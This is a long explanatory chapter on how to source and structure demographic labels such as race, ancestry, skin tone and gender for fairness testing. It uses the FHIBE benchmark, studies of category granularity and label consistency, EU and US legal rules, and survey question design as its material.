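Skin tone has two fields, natural and apparent, because a person's skin can look different from its usual colour in a particular picture, for example under dim light. Apparent tone is harder to label consistently. When two data suppliers labelled the same 70 images, their agreement was 0.85 for natural tone and 0.55 for apparent tone, where 1 is perfect. Having both fields helps a tester find the cause of an error. If a face detector fails when skin looks dark in the picture but works on well-lit pictures of people with naturally dark skin, lighting is the more likely cause.

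Each of the six colours is named after a Fitzpatrick type. People choose the colour that matches their skin, so "Type IV" in FHIBE doesn't mean that anyone assessed how the person's skin reacts to the sun.

### How many categories

A dataset with too few categories can hide the differences it was meant to reveal. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examined 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department. Patients could give a broad answer such as "Asian" or a specific one such as "Asian - Chinese". Their answers formed four broad groups and 26 narrower ones, including separate narrower groups for people who gave only a broad answer.

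Movva and colleagues tested how well risk scores predicted three outcomes: admission to hospital, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours. For machine-learning scores, they used four measures of performance, giving 12 combinations of outcome and measure. For each combination, they calculated the spread of results across the four broad groups and the average spread among the narrower groups inside each broad group. The spread inside the broad groups was larger in nine of the 12 combinations, and in some it was more than twice as large. Small groups give noisier results, which alone could have produced this pattern, but it remained when the team cut the broad groups down to the size of the narrower ones.

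Predictions for all three outcomes were significantly worse for Brazilian patients, whom the dataset places under "White", than for white patients as a whole. Of the roughly 126,000 white patients, 820 were Brazilian, so they barely affected the average.

Part of the hidden variation comes from how often each group has the outcome. False positive rates depend partly on this, and in all 12 pairings of broad group and outcome, at least one narrower group had a significantly different false positive rate. AUROC, which measures only how well a score ranks patients with the outcome above those without it, differed significantly in six of the 12. The findings come from one hospital, so we can infer little from them about how Brazilians or Koreans would fare elsewhere, but they show that equal results for broad groups are weak evidence of equal treatment within them.

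#### The loss of precision

Narrower groups contain fewer people, which makes their results less certain. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* people, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

Suppose a risk score is wrong for 10% of patients in every group. For the 11,211 Asian patients in the Boston data, the 95% confidence interval for that error rate is 9.4% to 10.6%. For the 500 Korean patients alone, it is 7.4% to 12.6%. If 50 of them are in one age band, the interval for that band is 1.7% to 18.3%, which is too wide to be much use. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many people.

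Rare outcomes make this worse. If 3% of the 774 visits by Korean patients led to a return within 72 hours, as in the dataset overall, the share of returns that the score failed to predict would be calculated from about 23 cases.

FHIBE has the same difficulty. One test measured how often the program FaceNet correctly accepted two pictures as the same person. The rate was 0.83 for 638 people of African ancestry (standard deviation 0.02 across repeated tests) and 0.58 for 11 people of Oceanian ancestry (standard deviation 0.22). FaceNet may really be worse for Oceanian faces, or a few difficult pictures may have lowered the score.

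Combining attributes shrinks the groups further. Age group, pronouns, ancestry sub-region and skin tone divide FHIBE into 1,234 groups with a median of nine images. Each person could submit up to ten, so a typical group might contain only one or two people. Testing this many groups also creates false alarms. If a system treated everyone alike and a tester compared each group with everyone else at the usual 5% threshold, about 62 groups would appear different by chance. FHIBE's creators therefore used only groups with at least ten people and applied a much stricter threshold when they looked for the best- and worst-served combinations. This makes the findings more reliable but leaves out the smallest groups.

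Listing many categories doesn't ensure that a dataset will have enough people in each. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) explain in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that the plan was a roughly even spread across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. The finished dataset has too many young people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people.

#### The privacy risk

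When only one person fits a combination of categories, any result for that group describes that person. Even without a photograph, a colleague might recognise someone from an exact age, a sub-region and an uncommon set of pronouns. FHIBE also publishes the photographs, and Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the subjects' anonymity. FHIBE's creators release disability, pregnancy, height and weight only as summary figures. Movva and colleagues similarly left out any diagnosis code that appeared fewer than ten times in a group.

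A designer can collect narrow categories and publish broader ones, or let approved researchers see the detail, but nobody can recover "Korean" from a file that contains only "Asian". This is a good argument for asking for the narrow category whenever the designer can keep the answers safe.

### Nested categories

In a nested list, each narrow category belongs to a broader one. FHIBE requires a region and makes the sub-region optional, so someone who knows only that their family came from Africa can still answer. Nesting also determines in advance which small groups testers can merge, so they have less freedom to choose a convenient grouping after seeing the results.

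The main drawback is that each narrow category has to be placed under a single broad one. In the Boston data, "Brazilian" sits under "White", although many Brazilians are Black, Indigenous or of mixed ancestry. Movva and colleagues followed the hospital's coding and US census guidelines, and acknowledge that the mapping is imperfect.

An optional second level also leaves some people with only a broad label. In Boston this was true of 92% of visits by white patients but only 9% of visits by Hispanic patients. People who gave only a broad answer may differ from those who gave more detail. For example, Black patients who gave only the broad answer had more recorded illnesses than those who identified as Cape Verdean, African or Caribbean. Movva and colleagues suggest that the patients who gave more detail were more often immigrants, who tend to be healthier.

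They kept the patients with only a broad label as a separate group. FHIBE's creators instead count anyone who selected only "Africa" in every African sub-region, which can hide a disparity. Suppose a system makes errors on 10% of 100 people with Western African ancestry, 20% of 100 people with Eastern African ancestry, and 15% of 100 people who selected only "Africa". If the tester adds the last group to both sub-regions, the error rates become 25 ÷ 200 = 12.5% and 35 ÷ 200 = 17.5%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to five, though the system has not changed. Keeping "Africa, no sub-region given" as a separate group avoids this.

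### One answer or several

If people can choose only one category, every person counts once and the percentages add up to 100. But a person with one Black parent and one white parent has to leave out part of their background, or someone else has to choose a category for them. Only three of the 24 papers in the review by Abdu and colleagues stated how they handled multiracial people. One put them in a "mixed" group, one put them under "other" and one excluded them.

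A single "mixed" category is better than leaving out people of mixed heritage, but it groups people with little in common. Someone with Korean and white parents and someone with Black and Indigenous parents may have very different experiences with a landlord or a camera.

*Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sets out much of the reasoning behind FHIBE. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues prefer to let people choose any number of categories for sensitive attributes. FHIBE does this for ancestry and pronouns, so a person who uses both "she" and "they" can select both. The groups then overlap, so the tester needs a rule for counting people who belong to more than one. Single selection makes more sense for skin tone, where a person can usually find one closest match.

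Letting people select more than one answer is the safer default for race, ancestry and gender. A tester who needs groups that don't overlap can still create them from multiple answers, using a published rule, but can't recover a second answer that people weren't able to give.

### Write-ins, "not listed" and "prefer not to say"

Andrews and colleagues say that open questions produce more accurate answers than fixed lists but take more effort to answer, and that someone has to sort the replies before analysing them. They recommend a fixed list with a write-in option, which they would avoid calling "other" because the word implies that people who choose it are outside the norm.

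FHIBE lets people write in answers for nationality and many physical features. To protect privacy, its creators publish these answers only as "Not listed". They can use the withheld text to improve the next version of the list, but outside testers learn only that a person's answer wasn't listed. The published options for ancestry and pronouns include no write-in. A person whose pronouns are missing can choose "None of the above", but even the creators can't learn from that answer which pronouns to add.

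"Not listed", "Prefer not to say" and a blank answer need separate codes. If many people choose "Not listed", the list is probably incomplete. A high rate of "Prefer not to say" suggests that the question feels risky or intrusive, which a longer list won't fix. Merging all three into "Unknown" makes it impossible to tell which problem a dataset has.

One paper in Abdu and colleagues' review found its most significant difference between people marked "Unknown" and everyone else. It set the result aside because "Unknown" is not a salient racial group. But a large gap suggests that the people without labels are unusual, so results for the named groups may be misleading.

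Letting people decline to answer means losing some data, and FHIBE doesn't offer that option for ancestry. Its creators acknowledge that some people don't know their family background. An "I don't know" option would have been easy to add. Without one, an adopted person with no records would have to guess a region or stay out of the dataset.

### Why FHIBE asks for ancestry and pronouns

Most earlier face datasets with demographic labels record race or gender. FHIBE was meant to use one form for people in 81 countries and areas, and no list of races means the same thing in all of them. Some countries also restrict the collection of racial data. World regions are easier to explain, and FHIBE takes its regions from M49, the United Nations' standard geographical scheme. Andrews and colleagues suggest asking, "Where do your ancestors (e.g., great-grandparents) come from?" The mention of great-grandparents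 limits how far back people need to go.

The main argument for using pronouns is safety. Anyone can apply to use FHIBE, and publishing a person's gender identity or sex assigned at birth could expose them as transgender. People are more likely to have made their pronouns public already. In response to the objection that pronouns don't reliably match appearance, the creators point out that gender and sex don't either.

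These are good reasons for a public, worldwide benchmark, but the resulting categories rule out some comparisons. A tester can't use FHIBE to compare error rates for Black and white people. A Black American might choose Africa, Northern America or both. A white American and a Native American might both choose Northern America, and Aboriginal and white Australians might both choose Australia and New Zealand. Egyptians and Nigerians are both African in this scheme, though the US federal standard puts them in different categories.

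Adding skin tone to ancestry narrows the groups but does not make them racial categories. "African ancestry with one of the two darkest skin tones" may be a useful group for testing a camera, but a result for it is not comparable with a FairFace result for "Black". A US employer also could not use it to determine whether software disadvantages Black applicants.

Pronouns likewise put transgender women, cisgender women and non-binary people who use "she" in the same group. FHIBE therefore can't be used to replicate the Instagram study's finding that face analysis services misclassified many trans men. The comparison table in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists FHIBE's pronoun groups alongside the gender groups of other datasets. This works for counting groups, but comparing their error rates would conflate pronouns with gender.

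The longer list of pronouns also affects the results less than one might expect. The supplement's performance tables have columns only for "she" and "he", probably because few people chose anything else.

A designer could keep asking everyone about ancestry and pronouns, and add a local question about race or gender where it is lawful and useful. That would restore some of the lost comparisons without forcing one country's categories on everyone.

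### Categories with the same name

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether copying the categories of an existing dataset keeps results comparable. They used four face datasets: FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. All four have categories equivalent to Black, White, Asian and South Asian, once FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian groups are merged.

Khan and Fu trained a separate classifier on 80% of each dataset, so that it would learn how that dataset assigns race to faces. They then compared each classifier's accuracy on the remaining 20% with its accuracy on the other three datasets.

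| Training dataset | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |

The datasets clearly have much in common, but a classifier trained on BFW matched only 64.1% of FairFace's labels. The labels may follow different rules, or the datasets may merely contain different kinds of faces. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. On average, classifiers trained on thirds of the same dataset agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, despite having only a third as much training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the rules differ. The evidence is suggestive, but the thirds of a dataset also lack the same kinds of faces, so their classifiers might label an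 unfamiliar face the same way.

The four classifiers agreed more about some categories than others. Khan and Fu measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The average was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. In the two datasets with several pictures of each person, the classifiers repeatedly disagreed about the same individuals, so averaging over more photographs would not remove that kind of error.

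High agreement between datasets may also be a bad sign. Khan and Fu infer that agreement on "Black" is high partly because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces. They collected 27 to 49 faces from each of eight ethnic groups and found that agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.96 for Koreans but 0.47 for Filipinos, 0.94 for Icelanders but 0.49 for Sardinians, and 0.89 for Gambians but 0.58 for Ethiopians. It was lowest, at 0.35, for the Balochi, from the west of South Asia. The exact figures are uncertain with so few faces per group, but the differences are large.

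People from northeast India belong in a "South Asian" or "Indian" category by geography, but many may look East Asian to an annotator. A designer who borrows a category should therefore copy its definition and some difficult examples along with its name. Comparing results across two datasets still requires checking that the same faces would get the same labels in both.

### Which country's scheme to follow

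Countries differ in what kind of group they count. Andrews and colleagues note that census questions about ethnic groups variously cover nationality, race, colour, language, religion, customs or tribe. Brazil treats colour as a continuum and considers many physical features, so a US list of separate races fits it poorly. Face datasets often use US categories anyway. FairFace's labels for how faces look are based on the US census categories, though the Census Bureau describes those categories as social definitions of race.

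In India, a US scheme can miss the relevant groups altogether. Caste is a hereditary social division, and India's constitution prohibits the state from discriminating by caste as well as by religion, race, sex and place of birth. Under the US federal standard, almost every applicant to an Indian bank would be "Asian". FHIBE's sub-regions would also group almost all of these applicants together, as "Southern Asia".

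Suppose the bank's software approves 40% of applicants from the Scheduled Castes, the official category for communities once treated as "untouchable", and 60% of everyone else. If one applicant in six is from a Scheduled Caste, a dataset that used the US list would put all the applicants under "Asian" and show a single approval rate of about 57%, hiding the 20-point gap.

For a column recording caste, the obvious list is the Indian government's: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, Other Backward Classes and a general category. It matches the records used to reserve university places and public jobs. But the Scheduled Castes include more than a thousand separate communities, so results for the whole category could hide large differences between them. The official lists also vary by state, so a community may be on one state's list but not another's.

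Official status and social treatment can differ too. Only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists can have Scheduled Caste status. Many people from Scheduled Caste communities call themselves Dalits. A Christian from a Dalit family doesn't qualify for the status but may face the same prejudice from a landlord. Official status is the right label for testing a system that allocates reserved places. For a housing system, the designer would need to ask about the family's community or find out what landlords infer from a surname. Because disclosing caste can lead to discrimination, the question should include "Prefer not to say".

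## Checking what the law and privacy rules allow

The law often determines where demographic labels can come from. In the United States, mortgage lenders have to ask applicants their race, but credit card issuers generally may not. An employer in New York City that audits its hiring software can't use statistical guesses about applicants' race. In the European Union, anyone who records a person's race needs a specific legal exception, and the easiest one to rely on is usually that person's consent.

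### Special category data in the EU

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is titled *Processing of special categories of personal data*. It prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers genetic data, health data, data about sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data used to identify someone. "Processing" includes collecting, storing and publishing, so the term covers nearly everything a designer does with a label.

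Gender and age are not special category data, so ordinary privacy rules apply to them. Skin tone isn't listed as a special category either, but a record of it may reveal someone's racial origin, so a cautious designer would treat it as one.

Article 9 of the GDPR has ten exceptions, and four of them matter most for fairness datasets. Two apply when the person has given explicit consent for specified purposes or has "manifestly made public" the information. The other two cover research or statistics, and reasons of substantial public interest, but both require a basis in EU or national law.

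Self-report fits the consent exception well because the designer can ask for consent on the same form as the answer. But the consent has to match the use. Someone who states their ancestry so that a company can test its camera hasn't agreed to appear in a public benchmark.

Annotator labels are harder to justify. Someone who writes "I'm a Catholic" on a public profile has made their religion public, but it isn't obvious that posting a photograph makes public the race a stranger would assign to them. A designer who labels photographs from the web will therefore probably need the research exception, and what it permits can differ between member states.

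#### Traits that data reveal indirectly

A 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union in a Lithuanian case, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), makes it very difficult for a designer to avoid Article 9 by storing only names and addresses and inferring race from them when needed.

Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published most of this online. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, even though the name isn't sensitive in itself. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that publishing data that allows this deduction counts as processing special category data.

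The argument was partly about the wording of Article 9, which covers data "revealing" racial origin or political opinions, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, observed that "revealing" fits an indirect deduction, while "concerning" suggests a closer link. On that reading, the rule might not have covered the partner's name. The Court rejected the distinction because the GDPR defines health data as data that reveal a person's health, and because a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the extra protection. The case for including inferences about race is even stronger, because Article 9 already uses "revealing" for race.

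If a designer in the EU attaches a race probability to an identifiable person, that probability is very likely to be special category data, even if the error rate is high. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the prohibition on processing such data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

Read literally, the Lithuanian ruling could cover any list of surnames, since many surnames suggest ethnic origin. But the case was about online publication, and it doesn't settle how to treat an ordinary customer file from which nobody has tried to infer anything.

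A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, would have narrowed the definition of special category data to exclude inferred traits. The official version of November 2025 left out this change, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposals To Reform Data And AI Laws* (2025). EU legislators were still considering the data and privacy part of the package in July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so designers should check whether the definition has changed.

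### The AI Act's permission to test for bias

The AI part of the package became law first. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process special category data to detect and correct bias. Providers are the organisations that develop a system or market it under their name, and high-risk systems include many of those used in hiring and lending. The amendment replaces that permission, in Article 10(5), with a wider one in a new Article 4a.

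Article 4a also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and it applies to AI systems and models that aren't high-risk. The regulation gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits. A city that uses such software could now check it for bias by processing ethnicity data itself, without relying on the developer.

The processing must be "strictly necessary". For the newly covered organisations, the suspected bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

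- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the task.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under strict controls that the organisation documents.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
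- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The fourth condition rules out using Article 4a to publish a benchmark and makes it hard to share labels with an outside auditor. The fifth complicates repeat testing. If a bank fixes its credit model and deletes the ethnicity labels, it will need new labels to find out whether next year's model has the same problem.

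Article 4a doesn't require demographic data to come from any particular source or oblige anyone to answer questions. A bank that has never recorded ethnicity still has to ask its customers or infer it. The first condition and the strict-necessity test should favour the less intrusive choice. If data from 2,000 consenting volunteers were enough to reveal a gap, the bank would struggle to show that it had to infer every customer's ethnicity.

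In response to the proposal, two EU data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, The National Law Review reports. The final text does require strict necessity. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, is more critical and counts special category data among the areas where the amendment "weakens or complicates" safeguards. Because the six conditions are the same for every organisation, the stronger reason for concern is that many more organisations can now rely on them, including some with little experience of protecting such data.

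The permission also takes effect well before the corresponding duty. EDRi notes that many obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028. Article 4a does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

### The ban on biometric categorisation

Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act also bans AI systems that use faces, voices or other biometric data to categorise individual people and infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, explain that such a system could lead a business to refuse service to people it believes are of a certain race.

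The ban applies only if all five of these conditions hold. Someone must market the AI system, put it into service or use it. The system must be a biometric categorisation system, it must categorise individuals and rely on their biometric data, and the aim must be to infer one of the listed traits.

The ban doesn't cover "labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as images". A tester can therefore run a race classifier over a lawfully acquired set of portraits to see whether every group is well represented. Running the same classifier on shoppers as they enter a store is much riskier, even if the store only wants totals, because the European Commission counts sorting people for statistical purposes as biometric categorisation. An auditor who wants to know whether security cameras flag one racial group more often would face less legal risk by labelling a stored sample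 of lawfully obtained footage.

To tell whether a dataset was "lawfully acquired", the designer has to check the GDPR again. A set of photographs collected from the web without a legal basis doesn't qualify for the AI Act's exception. Even for a lawful set, that exception lifts only the AI Act's ban, so the race labels still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

Many kinds of label fall outside the ban entirely:

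- Gender and age are not among the listed traits, so the ban doesn't touch software that predicts gender, whatever the moral objection to it.
- Human annotators are not AI systems.
- Names and addresses are not biometric data.
- The Commission also excludes categorisation by clothes or accessories, so software that infers religion from a headscarf or a cross would escape this ban, although the resulting label would still be special category data under the GDPR.

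### US rules for lenders and employers

American rules depend more on the type of transaction. For most consumer credit, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The ban gives loan officers less opportunity to act on an applicant's race, but it also leaves lenders without a direct way to check whether their decisions differ by race.

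Regulation C, the federal rule that implements the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex and to report the answers. Under the collection instructions that took effect in 2018, if someone applies in person and declines to answer, the loan officer has to record these details from "visual observation or surname", using only the broad categories. If someone declines online, by post or by telephone, the lender records that the applicant did not provide the information.

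The HMDA file contains some labels assigned by third parties, although Fabris and colleagues list it among datasets with self-reported labels. Separate fields identify the third-party labels, so an analyst can check whether a disparity changes when those labels are left out.

The share of missing labels also depends on how people apply. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications in its branches and 1,000 online, and 20% of each group decline to state their race. Loan officers label the 200 who declined in branches, so only the 200 who declined online, or 10% of all applicants, have no label. If the lender closes its branches and everyone applies online, the share without a label doubles to 20%, even though the same proportion of people decline to answer.

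For small-business loans, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed a similar use of observation and surnames, but dropped it from its 2023 rule. After several delays, lenders will all start collecting data under that programme on 1 January 2028, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules*.

Private employers with at least 100 employees report their workforce by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity on a federal form called the EEO-1. Self-identification is the preferred method in the instructions for the 2025 collection, but employers may use employment records or observation for people who decline. The reports contain only totals, so they don't show how many employees identified themselves and how many their employer classified by sight. For the same collection, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also removed the option of reporting employees as non-binary.

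#### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an annual independent audit of certain automated tools that employers use to screen candidates. For each sex and race or ethnicity category, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate for the category ÷ selection rate for the most selected category.

City guidance from 2023 says auditors can't use imputed or inferred demographic data for this. Auditors leave applicants with no known category out of the calculation, and the employer has to publish how many were left out.

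The exclusion avoids errors from guessing, but it can make the result depend on who chose to answer. Suppose 100 women and 100 men state their sex, and the tool selects 34 of the women and 40 of the men. The impact ratio is 34% ÷ 40% = 0.85. Another 50 women and 50 men decline to answer, and the tool selects 11 of these women and 20 of these men. Among all 300 applicants, the selection rates are 45 ÷ 150 = 30% for women and 60 ÷ 150 = 40% for men, a ratio of 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, but many employers use the "80% rule", a federal rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The published ratio would be above that threshold even though the ratio for all applicants is below it.

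The mortgage rule can require bank branch staff to label an applicant based on surname, but a New York City hiring audit cannot use a probability calculated from the same surname. The mortgage rule leaves less data missing than the city's rule but allows more errors.

#### The 2026 change to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Disparate impact is discrimination in which a seemingly neutral policy disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. The CFPB presents the change in its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, as a clarification of what the Act requires. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the rule drew about 64,500 comments and that, by the CFPB's own account, most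 opposed it.

The other two main changes narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes lifts the general limit on asking about race. Lenders therefore still lack self-reported labels for most consumer credit, and they now have less regulatory pressure to estimate race and look for racial gaps. They may want to keep testing anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

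### Why companies lacked demographic data

Written rules explain only part of what demographic data companies collect. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or related policy at 26 organisations. Most were at for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States. The interviews predate the AI Act and New York's audit law.

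Almost everyone described difficulty getting demographic data as a major barrier. Nearly all the companies that gathered their own data had gender and age, and often used them to look for bias. Few people outside employment, health care and parts of finance could get data on race. A product manager at a social media company said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'"

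The pattern matches the GDPR's list, even though most of the interviewees worked in the United States. Few thought the GDPR made collecting race impossible, and Andrus and colleagues cite guidance from the UK's data protection regulator that the GDPR doesn't prohibit collecting sensitive data to detect bias. Legal teams still tended to refuse. Under privacy principles, they were supposed to collect only the data they needed, and it was hard to argue that they needed data for a fairness test that might find nothing.

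Legal teams also worried that if a company found a disparity and didn't fix it, its own analysis could be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. Others feared bad publicity from asking users their race when the public already distrusted technology companies.

Inference didn't necessarily solve the problem. Some privacy laws give people a right to see the data a company holds about them, and it was unclear whether that right covered guesses about their race. One external consultant needed data on perceived race to study how users treated each other, and asked, "should I go around guessing everybody's races?"

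As a workaround, banks estimated race with BISG, as the CFPB did, but only compliance teams could see the results. Engineers sent them a finished model and learned whether it had passed. One interviewee thought banks did this partly to stop engineers from designing models around the test. But it also meant that engineers, who were best able to fix a model, knew little about what was wrong with it. Banks were also allowed to run optional demographic surveys, but so few customers replied that one bank used the answers only to check its estimates.

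A legal duty not to discriminate didn't guarantee that anyone measured discrimination. An interviewee in finance said that regulators didn't enforce the rules against discrimination based on sexuality because they knew data on sexuality were hard to get.

Article 4a removes one of these obstacles in the EU by giving companies a clear legal basis for testing. It does nothing about the fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

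### The risks of collecting, and of not collecting

Lawful collection can still harm people. Andrus and Villeneuve describe risks to the individuals in a dataset and to the groups they belong to.

The most familiar risk is that someone obtains a file linking people to a sensitive trait and uses it to discriminate against them. Governments can also use such data to detain or deport people. Leaving immigration status out of the file may not be enough, since country of birth, language and contact lists can help someone infer it. Methods for testing fairness without revealing individual traits were still experimental in 2022, so most tests required someone to link the trait to the person at some stage.

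Organisations can also misuse labels by using them for purposes people didn't expect. A company might collect ethnicity data to test its advertising system and later use it to choose who sees an advertisement. In a survey that Andrus and Villeneuve cite, most Facebook users were uncomfortable with sensitive traits being used to decide what they saw. Third-party labels make this worse because people may not know the label exists and may have no chance to correct it if it is wrong.

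Groups can be harmed when a convenient set of categories becomes entrenched. If a company reports results for the same five racial groups every year, its staff may start to treat those groups as natural and overlook everyone who doesn't fit. Collecting data for fairness can also expand surveillance of people whom companies and governments already watch closely. An organisation that holds the data and chooses the test also decides what counts as unfair.

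The main reply is that discrimination is hard to see unless someone measures it. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a cycle in which companies release a system, hear about an outrageous failure from the people it harmed, and hastily fix it. Google, for instance, removed the "gorilla" tag from its photo software after it was applied to Black users. One user could expose that failure with a screenshot. But if a credit model rejected 12% of creditworthy Black applicants and 9% of creditworthy white ones, no applicant could tell from their own case.

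This is a good argument for measuring, but it doesn't justify labelling everyone. With 1,000 labelled people in each of two groups and error rates near 10%, a tester can estimate the gap to within about 2.6 percentage points, whether the company has 50,000 customers or 50 million. A company could ask a random sample of customers for consent, restrict access to their answers and delete them after the test. It could also hide individual labels from analysts, as LinkedIn does with an encrypted measurement system. For very small groups, though, the company may have to label most members to learn anything.

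The argument is also weaker if nobody plans to act on the result. Andrus and Villeneuve want organisations to decide how they will govern and use the data before collecting them, and to involve the people the data describe. A designer could apply this by writing down beforehand how large a gap would lead to a change and who has the authority to make it.

The table shows how the rules above treat each source. The EEO-1 row is based on the instructions for reports collected in 2025, and the New York row is based on the city's 2023 guidance.

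| Legal regime | Self-reported label | Label from an observer or annotator | Inferred label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for race and other special categories | Allowed with explicit consent | Needs consent or another exception | Needs consent or another exception |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Allowed for strictly necessary bias testing, under six conditions | Same | Same |
| AI Act, ban on biometric categorisation | Not affected | Not affected if a human assigns it | Banned for race and other listed traits if inferred from an individual's biometric data, except when labelling lawfully acquired datasets |
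| US mortgages | Lender must ask | Required if an in-person applicant declines | Not a reporting method, apart from the loan officer's use of surnames |
| Most other US consumer credit | Lender generally may not ask | Not required | Lenders have used BISG for internal testing |
| EEO-1 employer reports | Preferred | Allowed if the employee declines | Not a listed method |
| New York City hiring audits | Accepted | Doubtful, since an observer's guess may count as inferred | Not accepted |

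## Asking people to describe themselves

A designer who is legally allowed to ask people about their race or gender still has to word the question well and get enough people to answer it. Someone who misreads the question can answer honestly and still give the wrong label. Even if every answer is correct, the measured disparity can be wrong when the people who answered differ from those who didn't.

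### Writing and testing the question

Many forms have a single box marked "sex" or "gender" with two options. A transgender woman can't tell from such a form whether to answer according to her identity, her body or her birth certificate. The US National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report for the National Institutes of Health, recommends that each question be precisely worded and cover only one concept. It also recommends collecting only data that serve a stated purpose and letting people decline to answer.

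In a cognitive interview, people answer a draft question and explain what they took it to mean. A few of these interviews will expose the worst misunderstandings. The designer can then give different versions of the question to random halves of a larger group to see how much the wording changes the answers. Asking the same people again some weeks later measures reliability.

A single word can affect whether people answer a question. When the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) tested gender questions for its census, 5% of people skipped a version containing the word "transgender" and 1% skipped one without it.

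The order of the options can also affect answers. People reading a list tend to favour options near the top, while people hearing one read aloud tend to favour the last few. Varying the order between respondents spreads this advantage across the options. NIH's *Recommendations*, a summary of the National Academies' report, lists features of gender questions that need more testing, including option order, translation and answers that one person gives for a whole household.

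A trial should use the same kind of form as the final survey. In a 2019 Canadian test, 0.1% of people using the electronic form left the gender question blank or gave an invalid answer. On paper, 8% left it blank, most of them over 70. Software can cause errors too. One of FHIBE's data suppliers had a form that couldn't stop annotators from choosing both a pronoun and "prefer not to say" when describing themselves. The supplier had to ask those who chose both which they meant.

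### The two-step gender question

The National Academies recommend asking about gender with a pair of questions:

| Question | Options |
|---|---|
| "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?" | Female; Male |
| "What is your current gender?" (choose one) | Female; Male; Transgender; Two-Spirit (for American Indian and Alaska Native respondents only); "I use a different term", with a write-in |

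Both questions also allow "Don't know" and "Prefer not to answer". Two-Spirit is an umbrella term for Indigenous identities that don't fully fit Western ideas of gender and sexuality.

The analyst reads the two answers together. Someone who answers "Female" and then "Male" is a transgender man, and someone who answers "Female" twice is a cisgender woman, whose gender matches the sex on her birth certificate. A single question, such as "Are you male, female, or transgender?", misses transgender people who choose "male" or "female". In the 2016 National Crime Victimization Survey, a US government survey that used a two-step question, about half of the people classified as transgender had given a male or female identity that differed from their sex at birth, and the single question would probably have missed most of them.

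People are willing to answer questions about both sex at birth and gender. In that survey, only 1.3% left either one blank. In the General Social Survey, 99.4% of people reported the same sex at birth in 2018 and 2020, and 98.7% reported the same gender. Earlier studies had found that answers about race and religion were less stable.

Some transgender people in interviews preferred to give their gender before their sex assigned at birth, because that order shows more respect for how they identify. Asking about sex assigned at birth first gives cisgender people some context for the gender question. Several small experiments found no significant difference in answers between the two orders, so the designer can choose either one and put both questions on the same page.

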